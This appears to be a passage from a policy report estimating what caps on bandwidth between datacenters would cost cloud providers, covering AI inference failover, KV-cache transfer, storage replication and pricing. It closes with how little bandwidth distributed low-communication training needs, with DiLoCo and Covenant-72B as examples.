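Martin and Dogar also measured how long Bedrock took to begin its answers. They sent very short prompts from seven AWS regions to Claude 3 Haiku in six regions, 40 times every 15 minutes for three days. They ran the test in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and collected more than 900,000 measurements.

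The nearest region was usually the fastest. But in London, northern Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile wait (the time that 95% of requests stay under) was longer for local requests than for requests sent to another continent. London was slower during its daytime, while Oregon had no clear daily pattern. The time to open a network connection stayed steady, so the likely cause was requests queuing for accelerators. Martin and Dogar couldn't observe Bedrock's internal operations to confirm this.

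Ordinary web services rarely send requests to another continent. A web page often needs only tens of milliseconds of processing, and the trip between regions can add as much as 200 milliseconds. A language model often takes several seconds to write an answer, so the same delay matters much less.

### SkyWalker's savings from different busy hours

*SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a router for AI requests, called SkyWalker in later work, that is designed around this difference. The router has a load balancer in every region, and each user's request goes to the nearest one. The request stays in that region unless every local copy of the model is full. In that case, the load balancer forwards it to another region that has room and a short queue, and that region's load balancer picks the copy that will answer.

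It is hard to tell when a copy is full. Answers vary so much in length that the same GPU could handle 20 to 50 requests at once in SkyWalker's tests, so a fixed limit works badly. SkyWalker instead treats a copy as full when any request is waiting to join the batch it is processing. In a test within one region, this rule raised throughput by 27% over sending each request out immediately.

Xia and colleagues estimated the savings using chat records from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Over the day, demand in a single region varied by a factor of 2.9 to 33, but the combined demand of the five regions they compared varied by a factor of only 1.3. A provider that bought enough accelerators for the combined peak would spend 40.5% less than one that bought enough for each region's own peak.

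They also ran a live test with a small model on up to 12 GPUs in the United States, Europe and Asia, with three times as many users in the United States as in either Europe or Asia. When requests could move between regions, nine GPUs answered as many requests as 12 did when each region had to serve its own users, a saving of 25%.

The 25% comes from tests on real machines, but with only one pattern of demand, meant to imitate American working hours. The 40.5% covers a whole day but assumes that accelerators in any region can serve any user. Real providers have customers whose data must stay in the country, and the chat records probably differ from business customers' traffic. A large provider's saving could easily be smaller than either figure.

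### Prompts and answers

Lucid Computing derived its figure of 5 to 6 megabytes of text queries per second from how fast a rack of 72 accelerators can process input. The rack can process about 450,000 tokens (pieces of text averaging about four bytes) per second when running a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters. That is 1.8 megabytes per second, which Lucid Computing tripled to allow for encryption, formatting and repeated attempts. The answers amount to 1 to 2 megabytes per second.

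If a site with 1,000 such racks fails and the provider sends all its text requests to one other site, the prompts need roughly 40 to 50 Gbps. The answers need 8 to 16 Gbps in the opposite direction, which has its own allowance. Prompts with many images take up to about ten times as much bandwidth as text, or 240 to 480 Gbps for the whole site.

The text figure could be too low for a service with long conversations. Many applications resend the whole conversation with each new message, and the model skips the parts it has already processed. *KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud provider in which 54 to 62% of the material was already stored. Lucid Computing assumes nothing is stored, because its design sends each request to a random rack. If a rack could skip 60% of its input, it could accept 2.5 times as much text, and the 1,000 racks would take in 100 to 120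 Gbps. That is just over the middle cap, although compressing the text or dividing it between two destinations would bring it under.

After such a failover, the new site also uses more computing power than the failed site did, because the stored material is lost with the failed site and each conversation has to be processed from the beginning. The new site might need several times the usual capacity for reading prompts until it has built up its own store.

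Prompts can sometimes reach another region without crossing a capped link. SkyWalker gives users one web address that leads to the nearest working load balancer, so if their local site has burned down, they reach another region over the internet. If the cap covered only datacenters, an edge site could also forward their requests to any region at full speed. But requests from a company's own software running in a cloud datacenter would still cross the capped links.

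The load on these links is normally much smaller, because SkyWalker forwards a request only when the local region is full. This fits Meta's remark that answering queries had only a modest effect on its backbone.

### Model weights

A site can't answer requests until it has the model's weights, which are the parameters learned in training. At one byte per parameter, Lucid Computing's example model takes up 6 terabytes. Sending it to another site takes about 5 seconds at the loose cap, 8 minutes at the middle cap and 13 hours at the tight cap.

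Providers send weights rarely, mainly when they release a new model or start to offer an old one in another region. One copy per site is enough, since the site can pass it to all its racks over its own network. (Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses inference, needs new weights far more often.)

A provider that has already stored the weights at another site can fail over without sending them. Even under the tight cap, storing a single model in advance is easy. Sending ten models of this size to a new site would take five and a half days, so a provider would have to plan ahead or ship them on disks. The 13 hours needed to send one model matter most if a site fails and the provider wants to use accelerators that were running something else.

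### KV caches

A language model answers in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the prompt and computes a KV cache, which holds intermediate results needed to generate the answer. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache for each token. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse the cache and skip most of the prefill.

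Prefill needs a lot of computation, while decode depends more on fast memory. Many operators therefore run the two stages on separate accelerators and send the KV cache from the prefill group to the decode group. They normally keep both groups in one datacenter because the caches are large. One running copy of a conventional model can produce KV cache at roughly 60 Gbps, which is more bandwidth than the text prompts for the whole 1,000-rack site use.

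Newer model designs produce far smaller caches. In a conventional model, every layer stores results for every token. Hybrid models replace most of these layers with layers whose stored results stay the same size regardless of prompt length. The table gives measurements from a trillion-parameter hybrid model running on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and the time each cache would take to cross an otherwise empty link.

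| Prompt length | Size of the text | Size of the KV cache | Time to calculate it | Time to send it, middle cap | Time to send it, tight cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | 200 megabytes | 0.44 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 8,000 tokens | 33 kilobytes | 324 megabytes | 0.72 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 32,000 tokens | 131 kilobytes | 735 megabytes | 1.84 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
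| 128,000 tokens | 524 kilobytes | 2.4 gigabytes | 7.40 seconds | 0.19 seconds | 19 seconds |

At the tight cap, sending the cache takes about three times as long as recalculating it from the prompt, so a provider would send the prompt instead, which is thousands of times smaller than the cache. At the middle cap, sending the cache is much faster than recalculating it, as long as few other transfers share the link.

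With conventional models, by contrast, sending the cache can take longer than recomputing it. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which sending the cache for 48,000 tokens over a 25 Gbps link took up to 6.5 times as long as the prefill. The link would have needed about 160 Gbps to match the prefill time, which is more than the middle cap allows. Compression doesn't make up the difference. The survey reports that one lossless method, SplitZip, made transfers at most 1.32 times as fast.

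### Prefill in one datacenter, decode in another

Hybrid models have smaller caches, which makes it possible to run the two stages of inference in different datacenters. Prefill-as-a-service, proposed in 2026, processes long prompts on a cluster of the fastest chips, then sends the caches to cheaper chips elsewhere, which generate the answers. The cheaper chips handle short prompts themselves. A provider could then use each type of chip wherever it has some.

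The test setup had 32 H200 GPUs for prefill and 64 slower H20 GPUs in a second cluster, with about 100 Gbps between them. Prompts longer than 19,400 tokens, about half of all requests, went to the H200s. Compared with 96 H20 GPUs in one cluster, the setup handled 54% more requests and cut the average wait for the first token from 4.4 seconds to 2.2. Most of the gain came from having better chips. At equal cost, the gain in requests was about 15%.

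These results are calculated from measured speeds, so they leave out some of the problems that real traffic would cause. The gain also depends heavily on which prompts are sent to the H200s. Sending every prompt, regardless of length, cut the gain from 54% to 16%.

The caches used an average of 13 Gbps, well under the middle cap, but the load grows with the number of chips. At the same rate per chip, a link could support about 25,000 prefill GPUs at the loose cap, 250 at the middle cap and two at the tight cap. The middle cap would allow a small cluster to work this way but not a large datacenter. With conventional models, it would allow only one running copy.

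### Sending the request to the cache

A provider can also leave the cache where it is and send the new request there. Google already does this for Claude models on its global endpoint. A repeated prompt goes to the region that holds its cache, or to the next available region if that region is full (Yao and Pareek, 2025, *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI*).

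Ling and colleagues designed a directory that lists which accelerators worldwide hold which caches. Every region keeps its own copy, so lookups don't have to cross continents. When they replayed the WildChat conversations, between 6.6% and 21.2% of the reusable material existed only in another region. Their router forwards a request to another region only if the prefill it would save takes longer than the trip. The cached match must therefore be a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long, depending on the distance. *GORGO* (2026) describes another router that also weighs cache reuse against network delay.

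Xia and colleagues found that requests from different regions overlapped much less, by 2.5% on average. Both results can be right, because Xia and colleagues compared requests in general, while Ling and colleagues looked at material that more than one person had used. Most requests share nothing with those on another continent, but a few popular documents and instructions recur everywhere.

This method sends text, so a cap would hardly affect it, and its availability limits how much harm a cap on KV caches could do today. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) predicts that caches will become a basic way for AI systems around the world to store and exchange information. If that happens, services may depend on moving caches that would be expensive to recalculate, and a cap would cost more.

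### What still works at each cap

The table assumes that inference has the link to itself and that the provider sends everything to one other site.

| Form of failover | Loose cap (10 Tbps) | Middle cap (100 Gbps) | Tight cap (1 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text requests from 1,000 racks | Works | Works, using about half the link | About 2% get through |
| Image-heavy requests from 1,000 racks | Works | 21 to 42% get through | Less than 1% get through |
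| Starting a model whose weights are already there | Works | Works | Works |
| Starting a model whose weights are elsewhere | 5 seconds' delay | 8 minutes' delay | 13 hours' delay |
| Moving conversations with their KV caches, hybrid model | Works | Works for a small share of users | Slower than recalculating |
| Separate prefill and decode sites, hybrid model | Works for large clusters | Works for small clusters | Stops |

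At the middle cap, the provider could still move the image-heavy requests by dividing them among three to five sites. At the tight cap, the text requests alone would need more than 40 sites. A single link could carry the prompts for only 21 to 25 racks.

The link would also carry all the other traffic between the two sites. Backups and file copies already exceed the tight cap many times over, so a provider would have to give prompts strict priority to get even 2% through. Some AI services also need more than a model. For example, a chatbot that answers questions from a company's records can move to another site only if an up-to-date copy of the records is already there.

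One unusual form of sharing would work even under the tight cap because it sends only tokens between datacenters. Martin and Dogar propose using idle chips in a distant datacenter to run a small model that predicts the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. In a test between datacenters on the US East Coast, the distant chips did more than half of the prediction work. The benefit shrinks with distance because each wrong prediction adds a round trip, which more bandwidth wouldn't shorten.

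### Spare accelerators if requests could not move

A provider that couldn't move requests between regions would need more accelerators in each one, both for busy hours and for failures. Suppose it has five regions, and each needs 1,000 racks at its own busiest hour. If requests can move freely and the 40.5% saving calculated by Xia and colleagues applies, the five regions need 2,975 racks in total instead of 5,000. For the service to survive the loss of a region, the other four must be able to carry the entire load, so each region needs 744 racks, or about 3,720 in total.

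If no request can leave its region, the provider needs 5,000 racks for the busy hours alone. It also needs spare racks at separate sites within each region. With n equal sites, the remaining n − 1 must carry the full load when one fails:

racks needed = peak demand × n / (n − 1)

| Arrangement | Racks for busy hours | Racks including spares | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests move between regions | 2,975 | 3,720 | Loss of any one region |
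| No movement, three sites per region | 5,000 | 7,500 | Loss of one site in each region |
| No movement, two sites per region | 5,000 | 10,000 | Loss of one site in each region |

With three sites per region, a provider that cannot move requests between regions needs about twice as many racks as one that can. The difference is 3,780 racks, or about 272,000 accelerators, and the provider that cannot move requests would still lose service if a whole region failed. If moving requests saves only 25%, as in the live test, the provider that can move them needs 4,690 racks and the other needs 1.6 times as many.

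Renting accelerators only for the busy hours would be expensive. Xia and colleagues list AWS prices of $37.56 an hour on a three-year contract and $98.32 an hour on demand for a server with eight H100 GPUs. Even if a provider could rent exactly what it needed at every moment, it would pay 2.2 times as much as it would for a shared fleet on long contracts.

A provider could use the extra racks at quiet hours for batch jobs like those Microsoft sells at half price, and interrupt the jobs when another site failed. This would recover part of the cost, but only if enough customers were willing to wait.

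The tight cap would still let some inference move between regions, so the true number of extra racks would be somewhat lower. The nine links between two regions of three sites each could carry text prompts for about 190 to 225 racks if nothing else used them. At the middle cap, a provider that serves mostly text would need few or no extra racks.

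## What the combined loss would cost cloud providers

There appears to be no published estimate of what a cap on bandwidth between datacenters would cost cloud providers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that restricting access to computing could have meaningful economic costs, since the digital economy makes up about 10% of the US economy, but it gives no figure for a bandwidth cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list low cost as an advantage of interconnect limits, but they mean the cost of installing monitors. Any total is therefore illustrative, and the one calculated here is for a hypothetical provider.

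### An illustrative provider with ten regions

Suppose a provider earns $10 billion a year from ten regions with one site each. Each region stores 100 petabytes and needs 100 racks of 72 accelerators each at its busiest hour. Each site sends an average of 50 Gbps to each of the other nine, about half the even estimate for Google. The 90 one-way routes between sites carry 4.5 Tbps in total, or 49 petabytes a day. The cap applies only to links between datacenters.

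The share of traffic that a cap blocks depends on how unevenly the traffic is spread. The table shows this share before the provider makes any changes.

| How the traffic is spread | Average rate on the nine busiest pairs | Loose cap (10 Tbps) | Middle cap (100 Gbps) | Tight cap (1 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 50 Gbps | None | None | 98% |
| Nine busiest pairs carry half | 250 Gbps | None | 30% | 98% |
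| Nine busiest pairs carry four-fifths | 400 Gbps | None | 60% | 98% |

### The order in which a provider would adapt

A provider short of bandwidth would probably start with the changes that cost it least.

| Step | Effect on traffic | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay bulk transfers | Moves traffic to quiet hours without reducing it | Copies arrive later |
| Compress data | Saves perhaps a fifth, because photos and video are already compact | Some computing power |
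| Cache popular data | Cut Meta's reads between regions by a third | Disk space and engineers' time |
| Move work to the data | Together with caching, cut Alibaba's traffic by 76% | Slower jobs |
| Duplicate storage and accelerators locally | Avoids some restorations and forwarded requests | New hardware |
| Ship disks | Takes over transfers that can wait for days | Delay and handling |
| Withdraw the service | Removes all of its traffic | The revenue from it |

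Delaying, compressing, caching and moving work are mostly changes to software. If compression saves a fifth and caching saves as much as it did at Meta, 54% of the traffic remains. A pair of sites that averaged 400 Gbps would then need 214 Gbps, and up to 23% of the original traffic would still be over the middle cap. If the provider does as well as Alibaba, 19% remains, and the same two sites would need 77 Gbps. Every pair would then fit under the middle cap. Both companies' savings came from jobs that read data across the network, so backups would probably shrink less.

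If this work takes 50 to 200 engineers at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $20–80 million a year. It removes 2,100 to 3,600 Gbps, so each Gbps saved would cost roughly $5,000 to $40,000 a year. Some of the work may pay for itself, since Uber's system for placing data was designed to save money.

Replacing a Gbps with hardware costs far more than saving one with software. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives the cost of a 1-gigawatt AI datacenter on the ground as $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. If a rack and its cooling use 150 kilowatts, each rack's share of the building cost is $5.3–9 million. One Gbps can carry the text prompts for 21 to 25 racks. If those prompts couldn't reach racks in another region, the provider would pay $25–49 million a year to build and run the same number locally, with the building cost spread over five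 years. That is at least 600 times the cost of saving a Gbps with software.

A sensible provider would therefore delay backups long before it blocked a prompt, as Meta did when it ran short of capacity. This is the main reason the loss rises faster than the shortfall, but it also does so because a late backup costs little until the delay exceeds the customer's recovery point objective.

Shipping disks is cheap but slow. Under the tight cap, the provider would still have 8 to 25 petabytes a day that didn't fit on its links after the software changes. That would fill about 350 to 1,050 disks of 24 terabytes. Assuming each disk costs $100 per trip, including wear, shipping would cost $13–38 million a year. But a disk that writes 250 megabytes per second takes about 27 hours to fill, and reading it at the other end takes about as long. The provider could save time by using more disks and filling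 each one only partly.

### Pricing the loss by transfer fees

The simplest way to estimate the loss is to multiply the blocked traffic by what customers pay to send it. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists $0.02 per gibibyte (1.07 gigabytes) between regions within North America or within Europe, $0.05 between the two continents, $0.08 for most transfers within or to Asia, and $0.14 for transfers to or from South America. AWS's prices between regions start at $0.01 or $0.02 per gigabyte, according to CloudZero.

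At $0.02, a link running at 1 Gbps all year would bring in about $73,000. The illustrative provider's total traffic would be worth $330 million a year at $0.02 and $830 million at $0.05. The tight cap would block 98% of that traffic.

This method overstates the fees a provider would lose, because a provider doesn't pay itself to copy its own search index or logs, and large customers rarely pay list prices. On its *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* page, AWS asks customers who transfer more than 500 terabytes a month to contact it, presumably to negotiate. That volume averages only 1.5 Gbps, so a customer large enough to fill a link under the tight cap probably has a discount or could get one.

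Lost fees would come almost entirely out of profit, at least at first, because most of the cost of a network is fixed. According to *Appendix Q* from an investigation that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished in 2025, several cloud providers said that incoming and outgoing transfers use the same fixed equipment. One said that extra traffic costs it nothing as long as the traffic stays within the capacity it has committed to buy. Another objected that it has to keep building capacity for billions of additional gigabytes a year. Under a cap, that provider could build less of that capacity and recover part of the loss over time.

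Fees also don't measure what the transfer is worth to the customer. According to Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026), data transfer, including traffic to the internet and between availability zones, makes up 10–20% of many customers' AWS bills. If a customer left because it could no longer keep a copy of its data in another region, the provider would lose the other 80–90% of the bill too.

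Recent fee cuts in Europe hardly change the calculation. In September 2025, shortly before many provisions of the EU Data Act took effect, Google cut its fees for EU and UK customers who use several clouds. The Stack reported that the lower fees cover only traffic sent over the public internet, without a service guarantee, between an organization's own systems in different companies' clouds. AWS lets EU customers request lower rates for eligible uses under the Data Act. In the UK, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop the fees for customers switching to another provider and to lower them for customers using several providers. The Google and UK changes apply to traffic between rival clouds, while most of the traffic under a link cap would be between one provider's own regions.

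### Pricing the loss by duplicate equipment

A second method is to price the equipment that would replace the missing bandwidth. For storage, *Amazon Web Services pricing* (2026), an anonymous price comparison, lists $0.018 per gigabyte per month at Microsoft and $0.006 at Backblaze, a cheaper storage company. At those prices, storing a petabyte for a year costs $72,000 to $216,000. An extra copy of all 1,000 of the illustrative provider's petabytes would therefore cost $72–216 million a year, and an extra copy of the most important fifth would cost $14–43 million. The provider's own costs should be lower than these retail prices.

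For accelerators, the calculation uses the savings Xia and colleagues found when requests can move between regions. If sharing saves 40.5%, the provider needs 661 racks to serve all ten regions and survive the loss of one. If requests can't move, it needs 1,000 racks for the busy hours, with no spares. The extra 339 racks would cost $1.8–3.1 billion to build. If sharing saves 25%, as in their live test, the provider would need only 167 more racks without sharing than with it. Over five years, the extra cost across the two cases would be $200–660 million a year.

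The provider may not need any of these racks, even under the tight cap. All the text prompts for one region's 100 racks take up 4 to 5 Gbps, and the region's nine outgoing links could carry 9 Gbps, so the provider could still move the prompts if it gave them strict priority. It would need more racks if many prompts contained images, or if the answers depended on company records that the other regions didn't have. If it couldn't build those racks before the cap took effect, it would also lose business while it waited. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt AI datacenter a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the datacenter's life. The 339 racks would use about half as much power as that datacenter.

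Spreading the building cost over five years probably overstates the cost of the accelerators. Computing hardware makes up only $12–20 billion of the $35–60 billion cost of a 1-gigawatt datacenter, and buildings usually last much longer than chips. Providers can also earn money by running batch jobs on spare racks.

The larger problem with this method is that local equipment can't replace a distant copy in a disaster. The method would include the cost of the extra disks but leave out the lost data.

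Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud gives an idea of what self-contained regional capacity costs. The Republic of Agora (2025) reports a planned cost of €7.8 billion. But Amazon will sell the capacity to customers, so if a cap forced a provider to build something similar, only part of the cost would be a loss.

Companies may also duplicate less than these calculations assume. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied datacenter openings in 158 countries after governments restricted transfers of personal data across borders. In most countries, the laws didn't change how many datacenters opened, but in what they call downstream economies, rules as strict as the EU's led to about a third more openings. These laws are the nearest real-world parallel to a link cap, but not a very close one, because they restrict only personal data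 and a cap would slow all data.

### Pricing the loss by outages

The insurance industry has made rough estimates of what companies lose when a cloud region fails. On October 20, 2025, many AWS services in northern Virginia stopped working after two automated systems tried to update the same data at once. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500–650 million. CyberCube, which models losses for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38–581 million, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*.

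The outage lasted 12 to 15 hours, depending on the account, so Parametrix's figure works out to roughly $33–54 million an hour. At that rate, a year without the region would cost customers $290–475 billion. A link cap would certainly cost them far less because, unlike with an outage, companies would know about it in advance and could adapt, and most services inside each region would keep running.

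These figures are more useful for estimating the cost of the longer outages that a cap would cause. Suppose a region of the illustrative provider fails, and its customers lose a tenth as much per hour as AWS's customers did. If the cap delayed their recovery by two days, they would lose another $160–260 million.

Customers would bear most of that loss. Insurance Business' *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M* reports that CyberCube expected AWS to reimburse companies for downtime. But a refund of service charges is usually much smaller than a customer's lost sales. Insured losses also leave out a lot, partly because cyber insurance often has a waiting period before it pays (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025, *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*). None of these estimates includes the value of permanently lost data, such as the data AWS customers lost in the Gulf.

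### A total for the illustrative provider

The total combines equipment costs and lost fees. It leaves out customers' outage losses, because the provider would pay only a small part of them. It uses these assumptions:

- Customers pay list prices for half of the traffic, and the provider carries the rest for itself.
- Under the middle cap, the provider keeps an extra copy of a fifth of its data. Under the tight cap, it keeps an extra copy of everything and ships disks as well.
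- The provider loses up to 1% of its revenue from withdrawn services under the middle cap, and 5–20% under the tight cap.
- Metering the links costs $1–10 million a year. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks, but equipment that resists tampering would cost more.

| Annual cost, in millions of dollars | Loose cap | Middle cap | Tight cap |
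|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster recovery: extra copies and shipped disks | 0 | 15–45 | 85–255 |
| Replication and tiering: engineers | 0 | 20–80 | 20–80 |
| Replication and tiering: lost transfer fees | 0 | 0–250 | 160–400 |
| Replication and disaster recovery: withdrawn services | 0 | 0–100 | 500–2,000 |
| Content distribution | 0 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| AI inference: extra accelerators | 0 | 0 | 0–660 |
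| Metering | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Total | 1–10 | About 35–485 | About 770–3,400 |
| Share of revenue | 0.1% or less | 0.4–5% | 8–34% |

Under the loose cap, the provider pays only for metering. Under the middle cap, most of the loss comes from replication and tiering. That part of the loss is mainly engineers' pay at the low end of the range and lost fees at the high end. Under the tight cap, the largest loss comes from services that depend on up-to-date copies in other regions. Extra accelerators could be the second-largest cost, or they could cost nothing.

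If the busiest pairs carry four-fifths of the traffic, going from the middle cap to the tight one raises the blocked share from 60% to 98%. The high-end cost rises sevenfold.

Much of that jump comes from the assumption about withdrawn services, which is a guess. Each percentage point of lost revenue adds $100 million. Even without any withdrawals, the tight cap would cost about $270 million to $1.4 billion a year. A regulator could narrow the range by asking providers how much of their revenue comes from customers who continuously copy data between regions. The provider would probably keep some of these customers, because its rivals would be under the same cap.

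A cap on all links would cost much more at the tight level, since most personalized web pages would no longer reach users. The 34% estimate would then be far too low for a provider that hosts websites.

The losses would also grow each year if the cap stayed fixed. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts that the international bandwidth of large content and cloud companies will increase ninefold from 2025 to 2035, or about 25% a year. At that rate, a pair of sites that averages 50 Gbps today would reach the middle cap in just over three years. The busiest pairs would reach the loose cap in 15 to 17 years, or in 7 or 8 if traffic grew as fast as Google's has.

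### Small providers and small customers

A cap on each pair of sites restricts small providers less than large ones. A provider with the same ten regions but a hundredth of the traffic would average 0.5 Gbps per pair, and the tight cap would restrict it about as much as the middle cap restricts the illustrative provider. A provider with ten times the illustrative provider's traffic would average 500 Gbps per pair, and even the middle cap would block at least 80% of that traffic.

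Small providers could lose this advantage if they rent space in shared buildings. If the law counted all traffic between two buildings, the companies in them would have to share one allowance. The law could instead cap each company separately, but a developer could then get more bandwidth by splitting its traffic among several nominally separate companies.

Small providers would also find it harder to pay for the adaptations. Employing 50 engineers costs $20 million a year, which is 0.2% of revenue for the illustrative provider but 20% for a company with $100 million in revenue.

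Among customers, small companies would probably suffer most. A provider short of bandwidth could raise its price or reserve capacity for customers with large contracts, and Coyer and Alafriz report that smaller firms have little power to negotiate stronger protections with companies like AWS. Higher prices would also shift part of the provider's loss to its customers. Under the tight cap, the illustrative provider could still carry 2% of its original traffic. If it charged ten times the old price for that traffic, it would recover about a fifth of its lost fees.

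Average losses would obscure how much the cap would hurt some customers. The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* makes this point about its own estimates of switching costs, which compare transfer fees with each customer's total cloud spending. The fees can look small by that measure even if one data-heavy system accounts for nearly all of them. A company that runs its website in one region might not notice the tight cap until a disaster, while one that keeps a database in five regions might have to redesign the database.

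### Investment in links for AI training

None of these losses includes the links that companies are building to train AI across several sites, which the cap is meant to restrict.

Sales of optical transport equipment, which sends data over long fibers, show how quickly companies are adding capacity. Dell'Oro Group's *Optical Transport Market Grew to $16 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that in 2025 sales for links between datacenters rose nearly 40% and direct purchases by cloud providers rose about 50%. The firm expected that in 2026 cloud providers would start building "scale-across" links, which extend an AI datacenter over several sites. By mid-2026 Dell'Oro had raised its forecast for the whole market to more than $18 billion, according to Lightwave's *DCI pushes optical demand to grow 16% in 2026*.

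Demand has since grown even faster. IEEE ComSoc's *Optical Transport Market +24% in Q3 2026 due to Hyperscaler Cloud Demand* reports that sales to large North American cloud providers were 75% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Some manufacturers were quoting delivery dates in 2028. 鲍 reports in *Ciena电话会* that Ciena, one of the largest manufacturers, had $7.7 billion in unfilled orders. One cloud company had placed an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a single new system.

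Cloud providers accounted for 34% of the optical transport equipment market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Optical transport equipment market up 15% year on year in 2Q 2026*. If that share held all year, they would spend about $6 billion on this equipment in 2026. That excludes the cost of fiber. A single Atlantic cable costs around €400 million, according to TeleGeography's *Infrastructure, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*.

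The sales figures don't separate links for AI training from links for backups, web content or AI queries, so $6 billion is too high an estimate for training alone. Companies with a separate AI network, such as Meta and Microsoft, could report what they have spent on it. A regulator would then subtract what the owner could recover by using the equipment elsewhere or selling it. Today's shortage suggests that owners could sell used equipment. But if many countries adopted the cap at once, the largest buyers would need less equipment and would have more to sell.

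## How much of an exempted link AI training would need

A law could spare cloud providers most of these losses by exempting their commercial traffic from the cap. But a training run could use the same fibers, so its drafters need to know how little bandwidth is enough to train a large model across two sites. That depends mostly on how often the sites have to synchronize.

### One exchange of a trillion-parameter model

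Suppose two sites each hold a full copy of a model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each site sends the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, per synchronization. The two transfers go in opposite directions, so each has its own allowance.

| | Loose cap (10 Tbps) | Middle cap (100 Gbps) | Tight cap (1 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one exchange | 1.6 seconds | 160 seconds | 4.4 hours |
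| Most exchanges in 90 days | 4.86 million | 48,600 | 486 |
| Training steps in that time, at 10 seconds each | Less than 1 | 16 | 1,600 |

Each training step processes one batch of text, and ordinary training synchronizes after every step. Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds per step, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider 10 seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for a large model. At 10 seconds per step, a 90-day run synchronizes about 780,000 times.

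The loose cap allows six times that number. Even if the accelerators sat idle during every exchange, a step would take only 11.6 seconds instead of 10, so the loose cap would hardly restrict ordinary training. At the middle cap, a step would take 170 seconds and the run would last 17 times as long. At the tight cap, the 90-day run would take nearly 400 years.

### Training with fewer exchanges

These slowdowns apply only if the sites synchronize after every step. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to synchronize much less often. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains alone, on its own share of the text, for several hundred steps. It then calculates how far each parameter has moved. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared copy, and start again from there. Each exchange is about as large as in ordinary training, but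 exchanges are hundreds of times less frequent.

In the main experiment, eight groups of accelerators trained a model with 150 million parameters and shared their changes to the model every 500 steps. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, the remaining 64,000 steps needed only 128 exchanges. The model's final perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. A third version reached 14.72 by making eight times as many updates one after another, but it took eight times as long.

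Waiting longer between exchanges somewhat reduces the model's quality. In the same paper, exchanging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity 2.9% higher than exchanging every 50. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a larger drop in quality for a small language model on two machines. Perplexity was 34.13 with an exchange at every step, 35.35 with one every 128 steps, and 36.37 with one every 512. Total traffic fell from 94 gigabytes at 128 steps to about 24 at 512. But with four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a better result than exchanging at every step, so other factors also affect quality.

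*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the original method with a 150-million-parameter model and found almost no loss in performance. It also scaled the method to a 1.1-billion-parameter model and tested training across machines in three countries.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the bandwidth further. Its method sends one part of the model at a time, at four bits per parameter, and keeps training during the transfer. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and saw no loss of quality from using four bits. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed about 300 Gbps between sites to keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time, while the new method needed 1 to 5 Gbps. The new method's requirement stayed in that range from 1 billion parameters to 100 billion, because a larger model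 also takes longer to compute each step.

### The largest runs so far

The largest finished run of this kind is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained it over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Every 30 steps, each participant sent the others only the largest 1/64 of its changes to the model, in rounded form, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This shrank each update by a factor of 146, to about 2 gigabytes.

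Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of exchanging updates. But at the stated limit of 500 Mbps, downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 16 other participants would take about eight minutes. The connections may have been faster than reported, so the 70 seconds is weak evidence of how little bandwidth the run needed, and the size of the updates is more useful.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% and 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of infrequent exchanges, but it does show that a model trained this way can roughly match a good model from 2023.

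*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, calls the 72-billion-parameter run about seven times the scale of the previous largest. That comparison is with the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and leaves out Psyche Consilience, an unfinished 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet. Psyche Consilience used a different method and scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

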